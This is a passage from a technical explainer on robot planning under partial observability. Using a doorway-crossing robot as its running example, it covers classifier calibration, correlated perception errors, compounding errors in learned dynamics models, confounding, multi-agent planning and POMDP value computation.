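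The paper offers two ways of handling doubtful classifications. Both use a score u, which is higher when the classifier is more likely to be wrong. The threshold method replaces the classifier's output f with a uniform distribution whenever u exceeds a limit, usually 0.1, so the image has no effect on the belief. The weighting method mixes f with the uniform distribution, as u × uniform + (1 − u) × f, until u reaches 0.5, at which point it ignores the image.

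The choice of score affects how accurate the belief is. One option is to set u to 1 minus the classifier's highest probability. A doorway classifier trained on balanced data would give "present" a probability of 0.18 after a quiet image, so u would be 0.18. The threshold method would discard the image and leave the belief at 31%, while weighting would give 12%. Both are further from the truth than the plain update's 9.1%, because the classifier's probabilities already included its doubt. Schäfers and colleagues mostly use Monte Carlo dropout instead, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.

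They tested the system in three small worlds with realistic or rendered images:

- In Intersection, the car sees photographs of real traffic lights. Driving through a red light costs 100, arriving while an ambulance is coming costs 200, and each step of waiting costs 1.
- FlowerGrid is a 5 × 5 grid in which each cell shows photographs of a different flower species. The agent has to pick one target flower, avoid picking poisonous ones and then reach a corner, for a reward of 100.
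- In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 grid with holes in the ice, which is sometimes slippery. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal.

The table gives average discounted rewards over 1,000 runs. All the methods except the two deep reinforcement learning ones plan with HSVI, an established POMDP algorithm.

| Method | Intersection | FlowerGrid | FrozenLake 4 × 4 | FrozenLake 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
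| Perception-Based Beliefs | −3.57 | 56.6 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| The same, with threshold | −4.47 | 52.3 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| The same, with weighting | −4.11 | 56.5 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Classifier output for the latest image as the belief | −3.41 | 45.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Deep reinforcement learning from images | −6.35 | 34.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Deep reinforcement learning from classifier output | −4.03 | 40.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
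| Image variables known exactly | −3.32 | 57.8 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Images ignored | −15.4 | 24.3 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The differences between methods are clearest on FlowerGrid. Its classifier was the least accurate of the three, and a system that used only the latest image scored 45.1, against 56.6 for the full method, which combined each image with the dynamics and the earlier belief. On Intersection, using only the latest image did slightly better than the full method. On FrozenLake, almost every method matched the one that knew the image variables exactly, so those results are little help in judging which is best.

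The comparison with deep reinforcement learning is also uneven, because the planner received the true dynamics while the networks had to learn how to act from 300,000 interactions. The results still show that when the dynamics are known, a small classifier and a classical planner can beat a single network trained to do everything. The score also depends on the planner. With POMCP, which plans by simulating many possible futures, the system scored only 30.8 on FlowerGrid, though from just ten runs. The paper attributes this to an inefficient implementation.

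To test robustness, Schäfers and colleagues added black and white specks to some of the images until the classifier was right only about 40% of the time, or replaced the images with pure noise. All three versions of the method degraded more slowly than the alternatives and did well at every noise level on FlowerGrid and FrozenLake. The deep learning methods sometimes did much worse than ignoring the images.

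Discarding doubtful images helped on Intersection when noise was common but hurt on FlowerGrid. According to the paper, this is probably because an uncertain flower classifier can still narrow 25 species down to a few, and discarding its output loses that information. Noise did the most damage on Intersection because the classifier was often confidently wrong about noisy traffic lights, and a method based on uncertainty cannot catch such errors.

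### Overconfident probabilities

Many robots accept the classifier's most likely answer as the truth and ignore the probabilities. Azran and Keren compared this approach with a system that uses them. Their system treats each fact about the scene as independent, rules out impossible states, such as one object being in two places, and plans for a small set of the most likely states that remain. Its plans succeeded in 32.6% of the problems in a simulated world of blocks, compared with 16.7% when it planned from a single best guess. On a task of rearranging groceries, the figures were 80.0% and 70.7%. Keeping the probabilities helps most when they are accurate, but neural networks often get them wrong.

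A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, and 4.9 points for a much older five-layer design. The larger network was more accurate but overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident, and larger networks have more capacity to do so.

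Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number T before turning them into probabilities. Engineers choose T using labelled images the network was not trained on. With two states, this divides the log-odds by T. A T above 1 makes the network less confident without changing which answer it ranks first. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the gap to 1.3 points.

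At the doorway, an overconfident classifier does more harm with each look. Suppose it was trained on balanced data but doubles every log-odds. A quiet image should multiply the odds of "present" by 0.22 but instead multiplies them by 0.22², or about 0.05. The belief after one quiet look is 2.2% instead of 9.1%, and after two it is 0.6% instead of 4.2%. No number of quiet looks with this sensor can bring the actual risk below about 3%, so a robot with a 1% limit would cross when it shouldn't. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would correct this fault exactly. It has to come before the division by d(s), which is correct only for calibrated probabilities.

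More recent networks can be underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this in newer image models tested on the kind of photographs they had trained on. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration gap of 9.4 points, which temperature scaling cut to 1.6. An underconfident robot looks more often than necessary, which is usually a less serious mistake than overconfidence.

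If a network is equally confident in its correct and incorrect answers, a single temperature T can lower its average confidence to match its accuracy but cannot show which answers are more likely to be wrong. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) gives this explanation for why temperature scaling failed in its tests on degraded images.

### Errors that persist

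Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can mislead a robot that looks more than once. The belief update multiplies the evidence from successive looks, which is correct only if the errors are independent given the state. If the camera freezes after the first quiet look and delivers the same frame again, the second reading contains no new information, but someone may have arrived in the meantime. The robot should therefore carry out only the prediction step, which raises its belief that someone is present from 9.1% to 16.4%. If it treats the repeated frame as new evidence, its belief falls to 4.2%. After nine frozen frames, repeating this error gives a belief of 3.0% when the correct value is 32%.

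Errors in interpreting camera images often repeat from one frame to the next, and a frozen frame is the extreme case. A person standing still in a coat the colour of the wall looks almost the same in every frame, so a network that misses them once will probably miss them again. Thirty frames from one second may therefore hold little more evidence than a single frame, but a filter that assumes independence will multiply all thirty likelihoods. Testing the network on separate photographs cannot reveal this problem, because it measures how often errors occur but not whether they occur in consecutive frames.

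Simulations of driving suggest that the length of a run of perception errors matters more than the overall error rate. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle that its perception sometimes failed to detect. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but further improvement made no difference. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for a car's perception, also considers sequences of errors. Misjudging an oncoming car's position once may be harmless, but several such errors in a row can produce a wrong speed estimate and lead to a dangerous left turn.

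More recent work on perception in planning has mostly left this problem open. In the Perception-Based Beliefs experiments, the agent received a randomly chosen photograph of the traffic light or flower at each step, even if the state had not changed, so the errors were independent by design. Azran and Keren tested how sensitive their method is to errors that affect several facts in one image, but they leave beliefs that change over time to future work.

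One solution is to add the cause of the persistent error to the state, as with the dead sensor in the previous section. If there is an even chance that the second frame is a copy of the first, a robot that includes this possibility computes a belief of 11% after two quiet images, between the 4.2% for a fresh frame and the 16.4% for a frozen one. A modeller can treat fog or glare the same way if someone can estimate how often it starts and how long it lasts. A robot can also move before it looks again, so the next image differs more from the last.

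### When training and use differ

A perception model usually works in conditions that differ from its training data. States may occur more or less often than they did in training, or they may look different, and only the change in frequency is easy to correct.

Scarbro and Mangal describe how an agent can change the state frequencies by its own behaviour, which they call control-based shift. For example, a robot that learns to avoid the doorway at busy times will see fewer people than the robot that collected the training images did. This shift leaves Z(o|s) unchanged, so a classifier whose output is properly divided by d(s) needs no retraining. The belief b⁻ accounts for the current frequencies. If the building itself becomes busier, the engineer has to update the arrival probability in the dynamics, but not the classifier.

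Some methods with formal guarantees are less robust to changes in how often each state occurs. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the perception model returns a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee assumes that the training data and the later data are exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same source. A model that always answered "absent" would meet a 90% guarantee in the building where people were present 10% of the time, but it would be right only 69% of the time on the robot's first look through its own door.

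A change in appearance is harder to handle because it alters Z itself. For example, fading light could make the camera miss half the people present instead of one in five. This is the error that made the robot in the previous section collide more than twice as often as it expected. Adjusting frequencies cannot correct it, and temperature scaling may not help either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images under simulated cloud. For a group of models trained on satellite data, temperature scaling left the calibration gap under heavy cloud almost unchanged (40.0 points before, 40.3 after), because the temperature had been chosen on clear images.

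Temperature scaling can worsen the match between confidence and accuracy when images are corrupted. Hekler and colleagues tested image models on 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity. Corruption generally made the models more confident relative to their accuracy, which partly cancelled the underconfidence of the newer models. Temperature scaling had already removed that underconfidence, so it could no longer offset the effect of corruption. For one model, EVA, scaling increased the gap between confidence and accuracy by 1.8 points at the second-highest severity and 3.4 at the highest. The traffic-light classifier of Schäfers and colleagues fits this pattern. Its best temperature on clean photographs was 0.96, which means it was slightly underconfident on them, but it was often overconfident on noisy photographs.

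Whether a change is in frequency or appearance depends on how the modeller defines the states. If the robot starts looking from further down the corridor, people behind the glass appear smaller and the camera misses more of them. If the only states are "present" and "absent", this is a change in appearance. If the modeller adds the robot's distance to the state, each combination of presence and distance looks the same as before, and only the frequencies of the combinations have changed. The classifier then needs enough labelled images from every distance.

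The two changes can be hard to tell apart. If the robot watches the doorway for a long time, a third of its looks should report motion. If the share falls to 23%, the camera may now be missing half the people who are there, or people may be present only 19% of the time instead of 33%. Both explanations predict the same share of motion reports, but the robot should be more cautious in the first case and less cautious in the second. Methods that estimate new frequencies from unlabelled images rely on the assumption that appearances have stayed the same, so they would give the second explanation. To check it, somebody has to open the door now and then and record who is there.

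## Dynamics models: predicting what an action will do

After choosing the state variables, such as a person's presence or a robot's speed, a designer still has to find out how they change. In the doorway example, the dynamics model T(s'|s,a) consists of the probability that a person arrives and the probability that a person leaves, both of which the robot has so far been given. If somebody occasionally opens the door and records who is there, the designer can also use those records to estimate the two probabilities.

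An error in T can mislead the robot even if its perception is perfectly calibrated. Suppose people arrive with probability 0.2 at each step instead of 0.1. After two quiet looks, the risk that someone is behind the door is about 7.7%, but a robot whose model still has 0.1 calculates 4.2%. More looks don't close the gap, because the true risk levels off at 6.5% and the calculated one at 3.0%. An error in the probability of leaving does much less harm. If people leave with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, the risk after two quiet looks is 4.7%, close to the 4.2% the robot calculates. A quiet look puts most of the probability on "absent", so the next prediction depends mainly on the arrival rate, which makes that rate more important to measure carefully.

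### Three ways to obtain T

A modeller can write T down from physics or known rules, fit the unknown numbers in equations of a known form, or fit a general function such as a neural network. A robot that switches off its motors and coasts towards the door illustrates all three.

Friction slows the robot roughly in proportion to its speed. If x is its position, v its speed and a step lasts 0.1 seconds, simple mechanics gives:

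x' = x + 0.1v, v' = (1 − 0.1c)v

The constant c depends on the wheels and the floor. If the manufacturer gives c as 0.5, the robot keeps 95% of its speed at each step, and T is complete without any data. If there are no physical equations to use, a rule can specify T instead. For example, a rule might say that a robot on a grid stays put when it tries to move into a wall.

*SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses using written equations to predict the motion of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The drone's state consists of its position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, and its action is the force of each motor. The equations are quick to compute, but a new propeller, a worn motor or an added payload can change the drone's behaviour considerably, and drag and wind are hard to describe exactly.

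Engineers therefore often measure the constants on the actual machine, which they call system identification. Suppose the coasting robot's log shows its speed falling from 1.0 to 0.94, from 0.8 to 0.77 and from 0.5 to 0.48 metres per second in three steps. The least-squares estimate of the fraction of speed it keeps per step is Σvv' / Σv² = 1.796 / 1.89, or 0.95. For the doorway, engineers only need to count. If the doorway was empty at 20 recorded steps and someone arrived after two of them, the estimate is 2/20, or 0.1. But 20 steps are too few to rule out the error above, since a true rate of 0.2 would produce two or fewer arrivals about 21% of the time.

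A neural network h can replace the equations. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of ‖s' − h(s,a)‖² over recorded steps. If the state includes the robot's position, the network could learn that the robot slows faster on carpet without anyone adding a term for carpet. But if every run in the log was slower than one metre per second, the data don't determine what the network predicts at two metres per second. The data can also come from a simulator. *Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026) fits networks to trajectories from the physics engine Chrono to get a reduced model for training robot controllers. Many systems mix these approaches, for instance by training a network to correct a physical equation.

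### Rollouts and compounding error

A planner usually needs to predict more than one step ahead. It applies the model to the current state, then to the predicted state, and so on. The result is called a rollout.

Small errors can grow over many steps. Suppose the model predicts that the coasting robot keeps 96% of its speed each step, when it really keeps 95%. If the robot starts at one metre per second, the predicted speed after one step is one centimetre per second too high. But the real robot coasts 0.1 / 0.05 = 2.0 metres before it stops, while the model predicts 0.1 / 0.04 = 2.5 metres. If the door is 2.2 metres away, the model predicts an impact that won't happen.

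An engineer who could measure only the position would have trouble spotting this fault early, because the predicted position is exactly right after one step and wrong by a millimetre after two. *RTS Smoother-Guided Learning of Physics-Based Neural Differential Models* (2026) warns that an error in an unmeasured variable may become clear only several steps later, when it has spread to the measured ones.

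A short argument limits how fast the error can grow. Let f be the true dynamics and h the model, and assume both are deterministic. Suppose the model's error over a single step is at most ε. Suppose also that when two states are a distance d apart, the model's predictions from them, under the same action, are at most Ld apart. If eₖ is the distance between the predicted state ŝₖ and the true state sₖ after k steps, then:

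eₖ₊₁ ≤ ‖h(ŝₖ,aₖ) − h(sₖ,aₖ)‖ + ‖h(sₖ,aₖ) − f(sₖ,aₖ)‖ ≤ L eₖ + ε

The rollout starts from the true state, so e₀ = 0, and repeating the inequality K times gives:

e_K ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹)

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives this proof, and *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gets the same bound by placing the condition on L on the true dynamics instead of the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the analysis to Asadi and colleagues (2018). With a one-step error of one centimetre, the bound depends on L as follows:

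| L | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 cm | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 1.0 | 1 cm | 10 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 1 cm | 16 cm | 11.6 m |

If L is below 1, the dynamics pull nearby states together, as when a ball settles in a bowl, and the error stays bounded however long the rollout is. If L is above 1, the dynamics push nearby states apart, as when a broom balanced on a fingertip starts to fall.

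The bound is often very loose. It assumes that every error is as large as possible and in the worst direction, but errors that vary at random partly cancel. For example, with L = 1, a hundred independent errors of about one centimetre typically add up to ten centimetres, not a metre. L is also set by the most unstable point in the region, which the robot may pass only briefly. In a corridor three metres long, the position error also cannot exceed three metres along its length, well below the bound of 11.6 metres.

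In practice, errors can also exceed the bound, because ε is unknown. A test measures the average error on states like those in the training data. Once a rollout drifts away from those states, the next step's error may be much larger than any error in the test.

Error can grow faster in the predicted total reward than in the predicted states. If the state error grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the error in each reward is about as large as the state error at that step, the error in the total reward grows with the square of the horizon. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves a bound of this kind.

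Some of the growth in error comes from noise in the process rather than flaws in the model. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) fits a model to a number that shrinks by a tenth at each step and then has random noise added. The fitted factor is 0.9001, almost exactly the true value of 0.9, but the model's mean squared error is still five times as large after 16 steps as after one because the noise accumulates.

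### Measured errors

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026), an independent replication, measured how the error grows in the Robotic World Model, which predicts a four-legged robot's joint positions, speeds and similar quantities 50 times a second. Singh tested the released version, then rebuilt the model from its published description and trained the rebuilt model in two ways. One version learned from eight-step rollouts, receiving its own predictions as input. The other always received the true state, so it learned to predict only one step ahead. The table gives the total absolute error as a fraction of the total absolute state, averaged from the start of the forecast to the stated length.

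| Length of forecast | Released model | Rebuilt, rollout training | Rebuilt, one-step training | Forecast of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.02 s) | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 8 steps (0.16 s) | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 100 steps (2 s) | 0.33 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 0.76 |
| 368 steps (7.4 s) | 0.60 | 0.59 | 4.57 | 0.99 |

The last column shows why a small one-step error is weak evidence of a good model. A robot hardly moves in one step, a fiftieth of a second, so a forecast of no change is more accurate than both rebuilt models. After two seconds, the model with one-step training is less accurate than that forecast, while the one with rollout training is clearly more accurate.

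These figures come from only four stretches of data, and the released model may have been trained on them. In a larger test, Singh held out each of the ten available recordings once. Rollout training gave a lower error at 368 steps on all ten, but the recordings all show the same robot walking with the same gait.

Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, found the same reversal on recordings of a real unicycle robot, which falls over without constant correction. They changed only the training objective. With one-step training, the median squared error was 0.005 after one step, and the median distance from the true state was 0.371 after 100 steps. Training on 40-step rollouts doubled the one-step error to 0.010 but cut the distance after 100 steps to 0.021.

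Rollout training takes longer (about four minutes instead of one and a half here), and an early error affects every later prediction, so the corrections to the network can become enormous. In tests on simulated chaotic systems, the usual Gaussian likelihood made the corrections infinite or undefined. Brunzema and colleagues avoided this with a score that penalises large misses roughly in proportion to their size, rather than to its square. *Learning the Right Abstraction* instead trains on single steps, which takes less computation. It saves the network at intervals and deploys the saved version with the lowest rollout error on held-out data.

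Rao and colleagues argue that better training objectives cannot remove compounding errors as long as a model feeds its predicted states back into itself. They predict learned latent variables instead, but their predictor also runs on its own output, so errors can still build up. *BeJEPA* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortens the chain of predictions when training a controller for a humanoid robot. It predicts a single step and evaluates the result with a second network, trained to summarize everything that will probably follow. This summary assumes a particular way of behaving, so it is less reusable than T.

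### One future or many

At the doorway, the most likely state after a look is "absent", with a probability of 69%. A model that outputs only its best guess will predict an empty doorway after one step and after every later step, because each prediction starts from the previous one. A planner that uses these predictions will send the robot through the door, with a 30% risk of collision. It will also assign no value to looking, because the predicted future contains no uncertainty that a look could reduce.

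A network that predicts numbers or images has a related problem when it is trained with squared error, because it learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If the fridge is two metres to the left in half the training kitchens and two metres to the right in the other half, the prediction with the lowest squared error puts it in the middle, where no kitchen has one. If most of the fridges are on the right, the prediction shifts to the right, whatever the robot's current kitchen looks like.

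A stochastic model gives a probability to each future or draws samples from them. For the doorway, T already does this. In *EpicWorldModel*, Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026) built a stochastic model for images, for a robot that has to reach something it may not be able to see, such as a fridge behind a counter. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers. A second network uses the recent lists and a planned series of actions to turn random noise into a possible future. Different noise gives a different future. The futures should be nearly the same if recent images already show what the robot will see next, and should vary if they don't.

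The planner generates many action sequences and samples ten predicted futures for each. A sequence's score is the squared distance between its predicted futures and an image of the goal, minus β times the variance among those futures, and lower scores are better. The planner keeps the sequences with the lowest scores, generates similar ones, and repeats the process. Subtracting the variance sends the robot towards places where the model's predictions are uncertain.

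In a large simulated maze with a limited view, EpicWorldModel reached the goal in 84% to 86% of trials, depending on the version. LeWorldModel, a similar system that predicts a single future, reached it in 64.5%, or 74% when its planner could try 20 times as many action sequences. In a second maze, where the robot was a four-legged "ant" with more complicated movements, EpicWorldModel succeeded in only 28% to 30% of trials, about the same as the systems it was compared with.

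The most direct test used simulated kitchens in which the robot had to find the fridge:

| Part of the fridge visible at the start | LeWorldModel | EpicWorldModel, no bonus | EpicWorldModel with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 50% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 50% to 80% | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 80% to 95% | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 95% or more | 10 of 22 | 21 of 22 | 19 of 22 |

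The top row suggests that the bonus helps when the goal is out of sight, but it covers only six episodes, and Feng and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. In the bottom row, the fridge was in full view, so there was little to be uncertain about, yet the stochastic model without a bonus succeeded about twice as often as LeWorldModel. Much of the stochastic model's advantage must therefore come from something other than handling hidden goals, perhaps from more accurate predictions.

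The variance is also a crude guide to what is worth finding out. It is high for the position of a fridge the robot hasn't found yet, which won't change, but also for a corridor where people come and go at random, which the robot could watch forever without learning anything useful. A planner that works with beliefs would look only if the answer could change its decision.

When sampling futures, it also matters which quantities stay fixed within a rollout. Suppose the robot's owner doesn't know whether the arrival rate is 0.1 or 0.2 and considers them equally likely. The rate should be drawn at random once per rollout and kept for every step. The chance that an empty doorway stays empty for 20 steps is then 6.7%. Drawing a new rate at every step gives 3.9%, because it treats a fixed but unknown rate as noise that averages out over the rollout. Brunzema and colleagues follow this rule by drawing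 one set of weights for the last layer of their network and using it for the whole rollout.

Singh found that the follow-up to the Robotic World Model breaks this rule. It runs five predictors and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. But at each step the code averages their predictions and feeds that average back to all five, so differences between them can't build up over time. Over 100 steps, the true value fell within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, when it should have done so about 68% of the time. Feeding each predictor its own forecasts raised this to 33%. The disagreement did rank the errors well, so it could show where the model was least reliable, but not how large its errors were.

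### What follows an action and what it causes

A model can predict recorded data accurately and still be wrong about what will happen when the robot acts. The Shanghai team's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* therefore requires a world model to predict both how observations vary together and how the environment changes under intervention.

The human operator who can see the doorway through a window illustrates the difference. Suppose the operator made 1,000 decisions for the robot. The doorway was empty in 700 cases, and the operator pressed "cross" in 630 of them. Someone was in the doorway in the other 300 cases, and the operator misjudged the situation in 15 of them, causing a collision each time. The robot's log contains the actions and the collisions but not what the operator saw.

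In this log, 15 of 645 crossings (2.3%) ended in a collision. A network trained on the log would learn that figure and pass a test on more data from the same operator. But if the robot crosses without looking and without the operator, it will hit someone 30% of the time. Statisticians write the two quantities as P(collision | cross) = 0.023 and P(collision | do(cross)) = 0.30, where "do" means somebody sets the action regardless of the circumstances. The person in the doorway is a confounder, because their presence affects both the operator's choice and the outcome.

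The log is also misleading about looking. Someone was in the doorway in 285 of the 355 cases where the operator did not cross. A model trained to predict the state from the action alone could learn that holding back makes people appear.

The problem would disappear if the log included the true state. T(s'|s,a) is conditioned on the state, so the fact that the operator chose the action would give no further information about what happens next. The engineer could work out the collision rate for each state and weight the rates by how often each state occurs, which gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. When nobody can record the state, the robot can choose some of its actions at random, but this is hardly acceptable with real people in the doorway. It can also learn from runs in which its own policy chose the actions, which are safe to use if the model receives everything the policy based its choices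 on.

The same problem affects models trained on videos of people. The Shanghai team wants to start from internet video and add descriptions of the actions afterwards. These descriptions may record that a driver braked, but not that the driver had seen a child behind a parked car. A model could then learn that braking is often followed by a child running into the road.

Checking whether a model uses the action at all is easier. Singh tested this for the rebuilt robot model and found that its forecasts changed with the action, but this doesn't show that the predicted effects are right.

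### Other agents

The doorway model describes the people behind the door with two fixed probabilities, even though they make their own choices. This works as long as their behaviour depends only on the state. If a visitor leaves with probability 0.2, the model is the same whether they leave by chance or after careful thought. T can also include another robot that follows a fixed program. If that program uses a memory, the modeller has to add the memory to the state.

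The method fails when other agents adapt to the robot's policy. Suppose the robot behind the glass door always waits for people to leave. Visitors notice this and stop hurrying, so the probability that they leave falls from 0.2 to 0.1 per step. The average wait rises from five steps to ten, and the robot's expected total reward falls from 8.5 to 7.0. A model fitted to the earlier data would not have predicted this change, because T reflected how visitors responded to the robot's earlier behaviour. If visitors adapt slowly and in a known way, the modeller can include in the state what visitors have learned so far. If visitors work out in advance what the robot will do, T depends on the policy the planner is choosing, so the planner can't treat T as given.

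The decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) extends the framework to multiple agents that share a goal. Each agent has its own actions and observations. The next state depends on the actions of all the agents, and they all receive the same reward.

Suppose two robots with the same owner stand on either side of the doorway, which is wide enough for only one. Both follow the rule "cross after a quiet look". When nobody is there, each sensor stays quiet with probability 0.9, so if their errors are independent, both robots start to cross 81% of the time and meet in the middle. With better sensors, they would meet even more often. Each robot needs to know what the other is about to do, which depends on what the other has observed. A belief about the doorway alone can therefore no longer replace a robot's history.

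The usual solution is to choose both policies together in advance and let each robot carry out its own. The plan can treat the robots differently, for example by having one of them always wait an extra step. But finding the best pair is hard. With two actions and two possible reports, a four-step plan must specify an action for 15 situations, so there are 32,768 possible plans per robot and about a billion pairs. If the robots could share every observation immediately and without penalty, they could be treated as a single agent, and an ordinary POMDP would be enough.

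A best joint plan is possible because the robots share a reward. If the second robot belongs to a competitor that wants its robot to go through first, there may be no plan that both owners prefer, and the problem becomes a game.

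## Reward and the choice of actions under uncertainty

A belief tells the robot how likely a collision is, but whether the risk is worth taking depends on the rewards. The earlier formula for the best expected total over k steps has a counterpart for processes with no fixed end, the Bellman equation:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s,a) + γ Σₒ P(o|b,a) V(b') ]

The same function V now appears on both sides. An agent that knows V only has to pick the action that gives the maximum.

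### Putting a price on collisions

Suppose the designer gives a collision a reward of −20. The discount factor can stay at 1, because each look has a reward of −1 and crossing ends the episode. If b is the probability that someone is behind the door, the expected reward of crossing is 10(1 − b) − 20b = 10 − 30b. At the start b is 0.30, so the expected reward is only 1. After one quiet look b is 0.091 and the expected reward rises to about 7.3, not counting the −1 for the look.

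Value iteration finds the best policy by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly, starting with no steps left, when the robot can earn nothing more. With one step left, the starting belief has a value of 1.00. With two steps left, the robot can look, then cross if the look is quiet and look again otherwise. This plan has a value of −1 + 0.683 × 7.28 − 0.317 × 1, or about 3.65. The value is 3.83 with four steps left and 3.96 with five, and it converges to 4.36.

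The policy that achieves this crosses whenever b is below 0.137. At first, a single quiet look is enough. If the sensor reports motion, b jumps to 0.78, and the next quiet look only brings it back to 0.29, so the robot then needs two quiet looks in a row. A higher penalty makes it more careful:

| Reward for a collision | Crosses when b is below | Quiet looks needed at first | Quiet looks in a row needed after motion | Average number of looks | Runs ending in a collision | Expected total reward |
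|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.137 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 9.7% | 4.36 |
| −100 | 0.059 | 2 | 3 | 5.4 | 4.3% | −0.12 |

With a penalty of 100, crossing after one quiet look is worth almost zero, and a second quiet look raises that to 5.4. Larger penalties would make the robot look for longer, but none could bring the risk below about 3%, because of new arrivals. The robot would still cross eventually, because the total reward for looking forever is negative infinity. A designer who wants to limit the risk to 1% can't do so through the reward alone.

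The total in the last row is negative because the robot can only look or cross, even when both are bad choices. If the designer adds an action "leave" with a reward of 0, the expected total rises to 1.22. The robot then leaves at the first report of motion and crosses after two quiet looks.

### What a look is worth

A look changes the robot's situation in two ways, since time passes and a report arrives. The value of information is the part due to the report:

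Σₒ P(o|b,a) V(b') − V(b⁻)

Here b⁻ is the belief after the prediction step, before the robot reads the sensor. With the penalty back at 20, V(b⁻) is 4.27 for the first look and the average value after the report is 5.36, so the report is worth 1.09. A report's value is never negative if the model is correct, because the robot could always ignore the report. It is zero when no report would change the best plan. For example, if b is above 0.982, the robot should wait for two quiet looks in a row whatever the next report is.

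Telling the robot the true state once, at the start, would be worth more. The robot would cross immediately if the doorway was empty and otherwise start looking, which would raise its expected total from 4.36 to 7.04.

Looking can also be the wrong choice even when the report is worth more than the penalty for looking. After one quiet look, crossing is worth 7.28. The next report would add 1.68 and the penalty for looking is 1, but someone may arrive in the meantime, which lowers the value by 1.63. Looking again is therefore worth 7.28 − 1 − 1.63 + 1.68 = 6.33, so the robot should cross now.

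### Exact solutions and point-based approximation

V is defined for infinitely many beliefs, but with a fixed number of steps it is the maximum of finitely many straight lines in b. A plan that fixes the robot's response to every possible report has one expected total if someone is there now and another if no one is. The plan's value is the average of these two totals, weighted by the belief, so it is a straight line in b. There are finitely many plans, and V at each belief is the value of the best one. With more than two states, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents.

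Kaelbling and colleagues point out that without a fixed end, V may need infinitely many such pieces. The doorway problem needs only four:

| Plan | Expected total reward | Best when b is |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 − 30b | below 0.137 |
| Look, cross if it is quiet, and otherwise wait for two quiet looks in a row | 7.18 − 9.40b | 0.137 to 0.452 |
| Look until there are two quiet looks in a row, then cross | 5.26 − 5.14b | 0.452 to 0.982 |
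| Look once, ignore the report, then follow the plan above | 3.74 − 3.60b | above 0.982 |

Finding these lines by listing every plan soon becomes impossible. Even though crossing ends the episode, there are 5 plans for two steps, 26 for three, 677 for four and 458,330 for five. Most are never the best choice, so an algorithm can discard them as it goes. For example, only three of the five two-step plans are best for at least one belief. The witness algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues avoids generating most of the plans that are never best. It searches for a belief at which its current plans fall short of the true value, adds the best plan for that belief, and stops when no such belief remains. Even so, Kaelbling and colleagues found it impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

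Point-based methods give up on covering every belief. They keep one line for each belief in a chosen set:

1. The planner collects beliefs the agent is likely to reach, usually by simulating runs.
2. For each of these beliefs and each action, it computes the belief that would follow each report and finds the highest existing line there.
3. It combines those lines with the immediate reward into a new line, and keeps the line of the best action.
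4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the values stop rising.

With the beliefs 0.09, 0.30 and 0.78, this method recovers the first three lines in the table and the correct starting value of 4.36. Without 0.78, the starting value comes out as 2.88, because the only plan that starts with a look crosses after any quiet report, even at a risk of 29%. Each line is the value of a plan the robot could carry out, so the result is never too high if the planner starts from such a plan. HSVI, the planner in most of the image experiments by Schäfers and colleagues, also keeps an upper bound on the value and works on the beliefs where the gap between the bounds matters most.

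### Assuming the state will be revealed

*Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) presents QMDP, an approximation that needs less computation. It solves the problem as if the agent could see the state, then averages the value of each action over the belief. If the robot could see through the door, looking would be worth 5 with someone there and 8.5 with no one there. At the starting belief, QMDP therefore gives looking a value of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 8.5 = 7.45, while the true value is 4.36.

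The estimate is too high because it assumes the state will become visible after the next action. At the doorway, this assumption makes waiting seem more useful than it is. The robot crosses only when b is below 0.057, and its expected total is 3.31.

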